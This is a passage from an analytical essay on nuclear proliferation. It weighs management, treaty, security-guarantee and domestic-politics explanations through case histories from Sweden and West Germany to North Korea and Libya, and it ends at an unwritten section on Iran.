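Hymans rejects lack of nuclear experience as an explanation, because most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years before they began their weapons programs, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were working in a new field. He also rejects lack of money. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013), he notes that Iraq spent about a billion dollars without producing any highly enriched uranium, and that the countries that failed were on average richer per person than those that succeeded.

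Hymans blames poor management for delays in nuclear weapons projects. Building a bomb requires careful, difficult work from thousands of scientists and engineers, who he thinks work best when they control their own methods and feel committed to the goal. Leaders undermine this work when they impose technical decisions, set impossible deadlines or promote loyal people over competent ones. They can do so most easily in what he calls neopatrimonial states, where one strong man rules and few institutions can restrain him. Most early projects, unlike most later ones, took place in states with stronger bureaucracies. A leader who badly wants the bomb may delay it by interfering more.

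China appears to contradict the theory, since Mao Zedong's government interfered in almost everything and still tested a bomb after nine years. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its scientists from politics. They finished in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities sent many of the country's experts to work on farms. Hymans argues that with a merely competent manager, China might have had no bomb by the mid-1970s.

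Reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) admired Hymans's book but doubted that management explains as much as he claims. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. He puts more weight on Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of skilled people and the poor choices of its chief scientist. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Fuhrmann objects that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest project in history even though it did not have strong checks on its leader. He thinks Hymans dismisses the leader's determination too quickly, since the American project is hard to explain without the Second World War.

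Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, which an exceptional manager or an unusual political moment can overcome. He says China's project, for example, did well when officials who favoured orderly government had more power than Mao's faction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an unexpected success can be attributed to one of these exceptions.

Fuhrmann's review allows a rough check. It classes ten of the 17 countries as having weak institutions, using a measure of government capacity that Hymans also uses but considers crude. Four of the ten built a bomb, compared with six of the other seven, which supports Hymans's argument. But of the ten with weak institutions, the two that began before 1970, China and India, both succeeded, while only two of the eight that began later did. Hymans would object that India had a capable civil service, which would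 leave China as the only early case. Weak institutions and late starts coincide too often to separate their effects in a sample of 17 projects, and several other things changed around 1970, including the arrival of the NPT.

The argument also affects the studies of foreign help. Hymans holds that well-run projects benefit greatly from assistance, while badly run ones benefit much less and may even suffer. In Yugoslavia, he says, international programmes gave talented scientists a way to leave. Fuhrmann doubts this happened in many other places. Hymans cites a supporting statistical study by Alexander Montgomery, though both sides accept that more cases need to be studied.

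### Members that tried anyway

Hymans gives the NPT little credit for the slowdown. He wants to explain why states that broke the rules did so badly, even though the rules were easy to break until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence services missed most of Iraq's project until after the 1991 Gulf War. But his list looks different with treaty membership added. The dates and durations below are his.

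| Country | Project began | Outcome | Position under the NPT during the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned after 33 years | Joined in 1975 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned after 8 years | Joined in 1975 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded after 18 years | Outside |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded after 5 years | Outside |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned after 13 years | Member |
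| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned after 12 years | Outside |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded after 29 years | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned after 9 years | Member |
| Iran | 1985 | No weapon so far | Member |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned after 6 years | Member |

Seven of the ten countries were members of the treaty for at least part of the time. So the treaty attracted some governments that were interested in the bomb, contrary to the simplest version of the selection argument. Of those seven, only North Korea has built a weapon, and it did so after announcing its withdrawal. Two of the other three countries also built one.

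Ten cases cannot prove that membership caused the failures, and not every failure is evidence of technical difficulty. War ended Iraq's project, an Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's suspected reactor, and South Korea gave up under American pressure. Those projects might have succeeded without outside intervention.

The treaty and the difficulty of the work could plausibly reinforce each other, however. A member that wants a bomb has to hide the effort. Narang (2017) argues in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state's strategy for getting the bomb affects its chance of success, and he treats hiding as a different strategy from sprinting openly. Kampani adds that a secret programme escapes the ordinary review that would catch bad technical decisions. Even a treaty with weak inspections could therefore slow a project down by forcing it into secrecy, where mistakes are more likely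 and last longer. The delay would give other governments more time to find the project and put pressure on it.

Technical difficulty works best as a restraint on the kind of government most inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) note in *Making it Personal* that many earlier studies had found little or no link between regime type and the pursuit of nuclear weapons. When they separated dictatorships centred on one man from other autocracies, they found that the one-man dictatorships were more likely to pursue the bomb. By Hymans's account, such dictatorships are also the worst at building it.

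Difficulty offers much less protection against well-run industrial countries. Michael Chase, another reviewer, concludes from Hymans's findings that American allies such as Japan and South Korea would be among the most likely to succeed, perhaps quickly, if they decided to build nuclear weapons. Neither Japan nor West Germany is among the 17 countries on Hymans's list, so his data on failed projects cannot explain why they have no bomb.

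## Histories of capable states that did not build the bomb

Historians use government archives to explain why countries such as Japan and West Germany did not build the bomb. The archives record what leaders wanted and feared, and what other governments told them.

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, offered three models that most later writers have used. In the security model, states build nuclear weapons to meet a foreign threat, and do without them when the threat is mild or an ally's protection seems good enough. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of politicians, officers or scientists at home, and a programme ends when its backers lose the political fight. In the norms model, states build or renounce the bomb to show that they are modern and respectable. Sagan thought the usual focus on security was dangerously inadequate. Farago (2025),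 in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several countries and largely defends that focus, arguing that security worries shape domestic politics and norms.

Other scholars have developed each model further. On the security side, Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been a central aim of American strategy for decades. The tools he lists in a War on the Rocks essay include treaties, security guarantees, arms sales, export controls, sanctions and threats of force. Etel Solingen, who studies domestic economic coalitions, argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have good reason to avoid the bomb, while leaders whose supporters want protection from the world economy have less to lose by pursuing it. Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006)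 that only a rare kind of leader really wants the bomb, one who sees the nation as locked in conflict with an enemy and as that enemy's equal or better. Maria Rost Rublee argues in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) that the treaty and the diplomacy around it changed many governments' view of what they ought to want.

Seven countries give these explanations a fair test. Argentina and Brazil are useful because neither had an American nuclear guarantee.

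| Country | Period of interest | Furthest point reached | American protection | Ratified the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1945–68 | Weapons research and a reactor that could make plutonium | No formal guarantee | 1970 |
| West Germany | 1956–69 | Joint project with France and Italy | NATO | 1975 |
| Japan | 1964–70 | Secret official studies | Bilateral treaty | 1976 |
| South Korea | 1970 to early 1980s | Weapons project and a contract for a reprocessing plant | Bilateral treaty | 1975 |
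| Taiwan | Mid-1960s to 1988 | Weapons project and a secret plutonium plant under construction | Bilateral treaty until 1980 | 1970 |
| Argentina | 1978–91 | Secret enrichment plant, with no known decision to build a weapon | No nuclear guarantee | 1995 |
| Brazil | 1978–90 | Secret enrichment programme and a probable test shaft | No nuclear guarantee | 1998 |

### Sweden

Sweden was near the Soviet Union and, as a neutral state, had no formal ally, so the simplest security model predicts a Swedish bomb. The armed forces asked the national defence research institute to look into atomic weapons in August 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first inclined to agree. But his Social Democratic party was split, and its women's federation and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, firmly opposed the weapons.

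From 1958 the Swedish government paid for "protection research", officially the study of how to defend the country against nuclear attack. Government scientists used the money to learn a good deal about building a weapon. Ministers said this preserved their freedom of action, and it let them put off deciding whether to build a bomb for about ten years. By then many officers had realized that a bomb would take money from aircraft, and Swedish diplomats had become prominent in the disarmament talks in Geneva. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

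Rublee emphasises the diplomacy, since a government that lectured others on disarmament could not easily build a bomb. The historian Thomas Jonter has shown that American policy mattered too. Washington offered cheap reactor fuel for peaceful use only, which made Sweden's original plan to run reactors on its own uranium, free of foreign conditions, look expensive. A US policy paper of 1960 also favoured helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, though it is unclear how far Swedish ministers relied on this. Still, domestic politics explains more than anything outsiders did, because the argument inside the governing party came first and delayed the decision long enough for the other influences to work.

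### West Germany

West Germany had much stronger American protection, yet its leaders looked for a way to get nuclear weapons. In 1954 the government promised not to make them on its own territory, but the promise did not cover making them abroad. The following year a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties. According to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government worried most that the United States and Britain would replace their troops in Germany with cheaper nuclear weapons. By December 1957 West Germany had begun a secret joint nuclear project with France and Italy.

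Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project when he returned to power in France in June 1958, and West Germany never tried again. But it kept its nuclear options open. It resisted early drafts of a nonproliferation treaty, backed American plans for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, and built a large civil nuclear industry. The political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that within several years its power stations would produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

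Historians disagree about why West Germany finally signed the NPT in 1969. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that guarantees were not enough, and that the United States also had to threaten to abandon its ally. His key document is the American record of a February 1968 meeting. President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat, that a German bomb would tear the alliance apart and that Germany might well be destroyed afterward.

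Lanoszka doubts that this warning was decisive. He says the West Germans had already given up the idea of an independent arsenal, and Barzel evidently left the threat out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the treaty, but Willy Brandt did so weeks after taking office at the head of a new coalition. Lanoszka also points out that American economic pressure achieved little on another matter. Under a 1964 agreement West Germany was to spend $1.14 billion to offset the cost of US troops, but it paid only $267 million in the first year.

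Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, sides with Gerzhoy, whose theory helps explain why 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. A later president could break any guarantee. But Miller asks why these governments failed to foresee that Washington would punish them, and suggests that it had no reputation for doing so before the 1970s.

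West Germany's signature fits Lanoszka's account better, because it followed an election and not a threat. Gerzhoy is more persuasive about the preceding years, when American pressure and de Gaulle's refusal left West Germany few ways to get a bomb. The case fits Solingen's account poorly, because Adenauer and his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, both wanted close economic ties with the West but still started the joint project.

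### Japan

After China's first test in October 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō privately told the American ambassador that Japan should have nuclear weapons too. President Johnson responded in January 1965 by assuring him of American protection. In 1967 Satō announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan does not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Two years later he privately told an American ambassador that the principles were "nonsense".

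Between 1967 and 1970 a group of scholars secretly studied for the Japanese cabinet's research office whether Japan should build nuclear weapons. They concluded that Japan could make a bomb but would gain little by it. Its crowded cities made it vulnerable in any nuclear exchange, and an arsenal would alarm its neighbours and divide the public. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but took six years to ratify it, partly because some conservatives wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

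Nearly every theory fits Japan, which makes it a poor test of any of them. Japan had an American guarantee, an economy built on exports, a strong public aversion to nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and few leaders of the type Hymans considers dangerous. American pressure seems to have mattered less than in West Germany. Lanoszka writes that the Ford administration did not press Japan for clear promises as hard as it could have. Today Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, so its restraint does not depend on a lack of material.

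### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan went further, and both governments wanted a bomb. President Richard Nixon said in 1969 that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and by 1971 he had withdrawn an American division from South Korea. This led President Park Chung-hee to begin a secret weapons project and arrange to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

American officials discovered Park's nuclear weapons programme in 1974. Over the next two years they threatened South Korea's alliance with the United States and the loans it needed for its power reactors. Seoul ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant early in 1976. Lanoszka considers South Korea an easy target for this pressure because its nuclear programme was at an early stage. Solingen's argument explains the end of the project better than its beginning, since Park's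 reliance on exports did not stop him from seeking a bomb but gave Washington considerable leverage over him.

Despite this pressure, South Korean interest in nuclear weapons revived in 1977, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops. One Korean scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend to South Korea the nuclear umbrella it already gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, since American nuclear weapons were already stationed in South Korea. Carter later dropped the withdrawal, but according to Lanoszka, South Korea kept violating its safeguards obligations into the early 1980s.

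Taiwan's government also wanted a way to counter the Chinese bomb, and Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History* describes the government's doubts that American protection would deter a nuclear attack. US records show that by June 1966 Washington knew of an apparent Taiwanese weapons effort. In the 1970s IAEA inspectors found signs that Taiwan was trying to produce weapons material. In September 1976, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016), Chiang Ching-kuo promised the United States that Taiwan would not develop reprocessing facilities, and Carter's officials later had to check whether he meant it. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, concludes from the documents that Taiwan strongly resisted US pressure and left Washington unsure of its intentions.

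Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in Taiwan's nuclear weapons project and a CIA informant, told the United States that the project had not stopped. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* (Cheung) reports that Chang defected to the United States in January 1988 after passing on details of the secret programme. By March Taiwan had stopped building a hidden reprocessing plant and had shut down a large reactor, according to *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Chang later said in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* (Taipei Times) that the United States was alarmed partly by a Taiwanese plan to put a small nuclear weapon on a fighter jet and send the pilot, who would not know what he was carrying, on a flight from which he would probably not return.

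The sequence of events is hard to explain without Chang, although he has an obvious interest in showing that his defection was necessary. American officials had doubted Taiwan's promises for a decade, and they forced the plant to close within weeks of getting him out. His information also arrived at a convenient moment, because Chiang died that same month and his successor was new to office and needed American support. Taiwan could not easily refuse, because the United States remained its main arms supplier even after ending their defence treaty in 1980.

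### Argentina and Brazil

Neither Argentina nor Brazil could rely on an American nuclear umbrella. The United States had promised in 1947 to help defend any country in the Americas, but in 1982 it backed Britain, a nuclear power, in its war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Argentina had more reason than most countries to feel insecure, yet it did not build a bomb, which suggests that military insecurity alone is not enough to make a state build one.

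Argentina and Brazil both had military governments in the 1970s, and both began secret enrichment work in about 1978, the year a new American law restricted nuclear exports. Argentina revealed its plant at Pilcaniyeu in November 1983. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges, and its air force dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. The two governments nonetheless signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, partly because American restrictions irritated them both. After civilians took power, presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney visited each other's enrichment plants. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, closed the Cachimbo shaft in front of cameras in September 1990. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material, and they accepted full IAEA safeguards a few years later.

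Solingen credits the economic reformers Carlos Menem and Collor, who wanted foreign investment and took office in 1989 and 1990. This helps explain the timing of formal inspections, but it explains the earlier thaw less well, since that began under generals and continued under presidents who did little to open their economies. Hymans has a better account of Argentina. He coded speeches by its leaders and found that the leaders were proud of the country's technology but did not regard Brazil as a mortal enemy, so they wanted to master enrichment without wanting a bomb. It is harder to conclude that Brazil did not want one, given the shaft.

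### How far to trust the histories

Documents can show the order of events and, less reliably, what people wanted. For example, they show that de Gaulle ended the German project almost a decade before Rostow's warning. A statistical table with one row per year would not explain why West Germany then signed the NPT when it did.

But all seven countries are in this group because they stopped, so looking only at the American allies among them would suggest that alliances prevent proliferation. Britain and France were also American allies, and they built bombs. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. American protection has therefore often failed to prevent interest in the bomb. The count doesn't show that protection causes that interest, since American allies included most of the countries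 rich enough to consider a bomb.

Officials' explanations are also weak evidence. Sagan warned that decision-makers have an interest in claiming they served national security, and that scholars can nearly always find some threat to fit a decision after the fact. Officials who renounce a weapon can be just as self-serving. Satō won a Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, partly for principles he had privately mocked. For Argentina and Brazil, some of the evidence comes from retired officials who met historians in 2012, roughly thirty years after the events and at a time when nuclear cooperation was a source of national pride.

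American records on Taiwan and South Korea are also far more open than Taiwanese or Korean ones, so historians can read the American threats in detail but must often guess at the discussions they provoked. This biases the history towards Washington's role, which is a reason to discount Gavin's argument a little. Lanoszka adds that the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have learned much from it. He also thinks nonproliferation was sometimes a by-product of other American aims.

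### Doubts about American protection since 2025

Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 revived allies' doubts about American security guarantees. If those guarantees had been the main restraint, one would expect interest in the bomb to grow, most of all in South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed enemy.

Most South Koreans favour having their own nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reported an August Gallup Korea poll in which 65 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent against. Even among those who did not think North Korea might start a war, 58 per cent wanted the bomb. But support has not clearly risen. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70%* (2026) gives East Asia Institute figures for the share who agreed that South Korea should have the bomb if the North Korean threat persists: 69.6 per cent in 2022,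 58.5 in 2023, 71.4 in 2024, 67.5 in 2025 and 69.1 in July 2026. The largest fall, in 2023, came after the United States and South Korea announced measures to strengthen American nuclear protection. The timing suggests that reassurance can reduce support, but support had recovered by 2024.

The government has not followed public opinion. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung said that "we cannot pursue nuclear armament ourselves" and warned of a regional domino effect, according to Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*. In October he responded to strains with Washington by stressing conventional strength. The Korea Times' *President reaffirms push to reclaim wartime OPCON by 2028* (2026) reports that he wants to take back wartime command of South Korean forces from the United States and that he called the disagreements over investment and intelligence manageable.

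Japan is debating a more limited change. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in October that her government still upheld the three non-nuclear principles but that their wording in new security documents was open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). The main proposal is an exception that would let American ships carrying nuclear weapons dock in an emergency. Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari* notes that Japanese governments have accepted this possibility since 2010. Putting it in writing would tie Japan more closely to American weapons, which is nearly the opposite of building its own. The danger may be that Japan and South Korea would imitate each other. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a US survey suggesting that support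 for nuclear weapons in either country could rise rapidly if the other went nuclear first.

Official language has changed most sharply in Poland. In February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki said the country should start working towards its own nuclear capability while respecting international rules, as ČT24's *Polsko by podle Nawrockého mělo mít vlastní jaderný program* reported. Those two aims conflict if he meant a Polish bomb, since Poland is a member of the NPT. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski cited the treaty in response, according to Refresher's *Prezident Nawrocki žiada jadrové zbrane pre Poľsko. Majú ich chrániť pred Ruskom*. The government, which sets policy, was by August rejecting even hosting allied nuclear weapons, despite objections from the president's office, as Notes from Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons*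 (2026) reported. Nawrocki's predecessor, Andrzej Duda, told Euronews (2026) in September that he would like Poland to have nuclear weapons.

ČT24 reported that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed in February that he had opened talks with French President Emmanuel Macron on European nuclear deterrence. Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify, so building its own would break two treaties. Some Germans had already raised the idea of a German bomb after Trump's first election, and *Keine Atombombe, Bitte* (Kühn and Volpe, 2017) argued against it.

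None of these four governments has announced a weapons programme. So far they have responded to their declining trust in the United States mostly by seeking more protection from allies or spending more on conventional arms. This is evidence against the view that only American guarantees stop them from building nuclear weapons, though two years is a short time to judge by.

### Restraint without monitoring

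Of the seven histories, only South Korea's and Taiwan's clearly show a government that wanted a bomb and stopped pursuing it because outsiders found out. The monitoring covered only reactors, a purchase from a French company and the work of a few institutes, and in Taiwan the decisive information came from one man. These two cases support the claim that governments can restrain a determined proliferator without watching whole populations, provided they also have something to threaten it with.

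The other five cases provide much less evidence about monitoring, because inspectors could hardly have caught these countries building weapons that their leaders had not decided to build. Swedish politicians debated building a bomb and decided against it, Japanese officials studied one and saw little use for it, and Argentina's leaders probably never decided to build one. West Germany gave up after France withdrew from their partnership and West German politics changed. Brazil may have come closer, but its civilian presidents shut down the military's work before the joint inspections began.

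Monitoring can still help keep a state that doesn't want the bomb from changing its mind. Argentina and Brazil each had less reason to reconsider once they could check the other's plants, and monitoring may also reassure Japan and South Korea if each fears that the other will build a bomb first. But this reassurance works on governments that would rather not have the bomb. The people Bostrom worries about would want it whatever their neighbours did, so most of these histories are weak evidence that anyone could restrain them.

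## Histories of states that built the bomb or bargained over it

Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons over the objections of other governments, above all the United States. In each case the US government knew about the main site years before the first weapon, so a failure to detect the work only partly explains why they succeeded. More often, the United States had no penalty it was willing to use. South Africa dismantled its weapons, Libya gave up its programme, and Iran accepted limits in 2015 but began to break them a year after the United States abandoned the agreement.

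### Israel

Israel made its bomb at a complex near Dimona in the Negev desert, after a secret agreement with France in 1957. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes an underground plant there, six storeys deep, for separating plutonium. Very few people in either country knew of it. American officials discovered the project late in 1960, and that December one intelligence committee concluded that it included a separation plant. Yet for years afterwards, American estimates treated Israel as undecided on whether to build one. Cohen and Burr cannot explain why the finding disappeared.

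In July 1963 President Kennedy warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol agreed to visits but never committed to the two a year that Kennedy wanted. According to the National Security Archive (2019), American scientists visited once a year from 1964 to 1969. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had pointed out beforehand that visitors without access to the plant's records could not rule out military use.

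Staff at Dimona spent weeks before each American visit disguising the site. In 1965 the director told the Americans that used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel kept it and was soon reprocessing it every six months. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a report from Tel Aviv that a separation plant at Dimona was finished or nearly so. The team that visited in April still concluded that there was no such plant. About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

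American officials did not know this when they argued over Israel in 1969. The Johnson administration had agreed to sell Israel Phantom fighter jets without settling what Israel meant by its promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region. Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, took the word to mean testing or announcing a weapon. Paul Warnke, who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought having all the parts would count. Burr and Cohen (2014) show that most of President Nixon's senior officials favoured pressure, and that the Pentagon wanted to use the undelivered jets as leverage. Nixon refused. That September he reached a private understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir, and neither country's archives seem to hold a record of it. The inspections ended the same year.

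The United States had its chance to prevent an Israeli bomb before 1969, when Kennedy's threat won access to Dimona, but the access was too limited to expose the deception. By 1969 Israel already had the bomb. The usual criticism, that the United States chose not to press an ally, is fair for that year, though the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* notes that cancelling the jets would have been politically disastrous at home. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that Israel now has about 90 warheads.

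### India

India took the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that began operating in 1960. Abraham and Ramana quote the agreement with Canada, which required India to use the reactor and its products for "peaceful purposes only". The United States provided heavy water for the reactor on a similar condition.

Indian officials maintained that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. The United States rejected this view in a formal warning in November 1970, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, and Canada warned the following year that an explosion would make it reconsider nuclear cooperation. The suppliers also had reason to doubt their own checks. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an American diplomatic cable, reports that Canada's nuclear regulator believed in 1972 that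 India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised work on a nuclear device in September 1972, and a team of about 75 scientists and engineers designed it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. India detonated the device on 18 May 1974. The test surprised Washington, partly because Nixon's officials had given India low priority and the intelligence agencies were not looking for preparations, as Burr explains in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

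The supplier's condition depended on India's own interpretation of the word "peaceful", and it failed. Abraham and Ramana point out that there is no inherent technical difference between a peaceful nuclear explosion and a military one. India had not joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and the main suppliers tightened their export rules, but in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the most important of those rules. India can now import reactors while keeping an arsenal that Kristensen and Korda put at about 190 warheads.

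### Pakistan

Pakistan began its bomb project in 1972, just after losing a war with India. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States then needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 Congress waived the sanctions for six years to allow a $3.2 billion aid package.

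A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989, despite growing evidence that Pakistan could assemble one quickly. Bush declined to certify it in October 1990, twenty months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Aid ended, and the United States withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had begun paying for. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and came under more sanctions, most of which Washington lifted after the attacks of September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

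American intelligence had found the programme and Congress had passed the penalty, but successive presidents gave priority to other things they wanted from Pakistan. Defenders of the aid argued that conventional weapons would make Pakistan feel safer and that a cut-off would end American influence. They may have been partly right, since Miller found that sanctions rarely stop a programme already under way. Enforcing the sanctions consistently might only have delayed the bomb. Even so, other governments could see that American sanctions were negotiable for a country that was useful enough.

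### North Korea

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after IAEA inspectors had found that its declaration of plutonium was false. It suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down its one working reactor and its reprocessing plant, and stopped building two much larger reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, which also covered about 8,000 used fuel rods. In return, North Korea was to get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material. The United States also promised assurances against nuclear attack and steps towards normal relations. According to the Arms Control Association's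 *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete. The CIA thought the missing plutonium was enough for one or two weapons.

The freeze lasted eight years. Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat who had helped to negotiate it, said in 2003 that North Korea might otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. Most of those weapons would have required plutonium from the two unfinished reactors. Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* cites an estimate that the small reactor could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, or roughly eight during the freeze, in addition to the several bombs that North Korea could have made from the stored rods. Stopping work on the two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, was therefore probably the agreement's main achievement.

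The rest of the bargain went slowly. The first new reactor was due in 2003, but builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. North Korea's 1998 missile test over Japan had damaged relations. The yearly cost of the oil also rose from about $30 million to over $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), so the administration had to keep asking Congress for more money.

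Then American intelligence found that North Korea was seeking equipment to enrich uranium, which the freeze at Yongbyon did not cover. In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang, and Washington announced that they had admitted to an enrichment programme. Kerr notes that North Korea repeatedly denied any such admission. The Arms Control Association writes that the country later conceded that the programme existed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

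The agreement collapsed within three months of Kelly's visit. The consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries in November. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of it in 1993. By the end of April it had restarted the reactor and told American officials that it had nuclear weapons and had reprocessed the stored fuel.

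John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the enrichment finding "the hammer I had been looking for" to break the agreement. North Korea had cheated, and an administration that ignored it would have been paying for a freeze that covered plutonium but not uranium. But the response ended the plutonium freeze, which was working. North Korea recovered the plutonium in the rods within months, while uranium enrichment would still have taken it years. Six-nation talks followed, and in October 2006 North Korea tested its first bomb.

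Antena 3's *Coreea de Nord accelerează producția de arme nucleare* (2026) reports that North Korea has barred IAEA inspectors since 2009, so outsiders judge its output largely from satellite pictures, and their estimates of the arsenal differ widely. Kristensen and Korda think North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had material for at least 90. In August South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120, according to i24NEWS's *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026), while The Jerusalem Post's *Seoul estimates North Korea has 120 nuclear warheads* cites President Trump's figure of 57. A think tank had already suggested 150, according to Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. Some of the gap may come from counting material as finished weapons. It is clearer that the arsenal is growing. IAEA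 director general Rafael Grossi told his board in November that North Korea had expanded an older enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to Zwirko (2026), in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*.

### South Africa and Libya

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It had six bombs, all made with highly enriched uranium, when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered their dismantlement, joined the NPT in July 1991 and revealed the programme in March 1993. By then Cuban troops had left Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Some critics suspect he also did not want to leave a bomb to a government led by the African National Congress. Nelson Mandela's government took office in 1994 and kept to the decision.

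Diplomacy played only a modest part in South Africa's disarmament. Most sanctions on the country were a response to apartheid, and nobody offered de Klerk a written bargain over the bomb. Outside governments made disarmament attractive, but he was able to disarm because he had changed policy at home and the regional war had ended.

Libya made a more explicit trade. Muammar Gaddafi's officials approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. Western governments later seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya from Khan's smuggling network. In December, Gaddafi renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Aircraft took the most sensitive equipment and the weapon designs to the United States early in 2004. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

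Officials in the Bush administration said Libya gave up its weapons programmes out of fear after the invasion of Iraq. Others stress that Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s and had raised the programmes with American officials before 2003. The two explanations are compatible, since Gaddafi could have wanted trade for years and then settled quickly because he was afraid. He also had little to give up, because after three decades Libya had only a few working centrifuges and crates of parts that its engineers had not assembled.

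### The 2015 agreement with Iran

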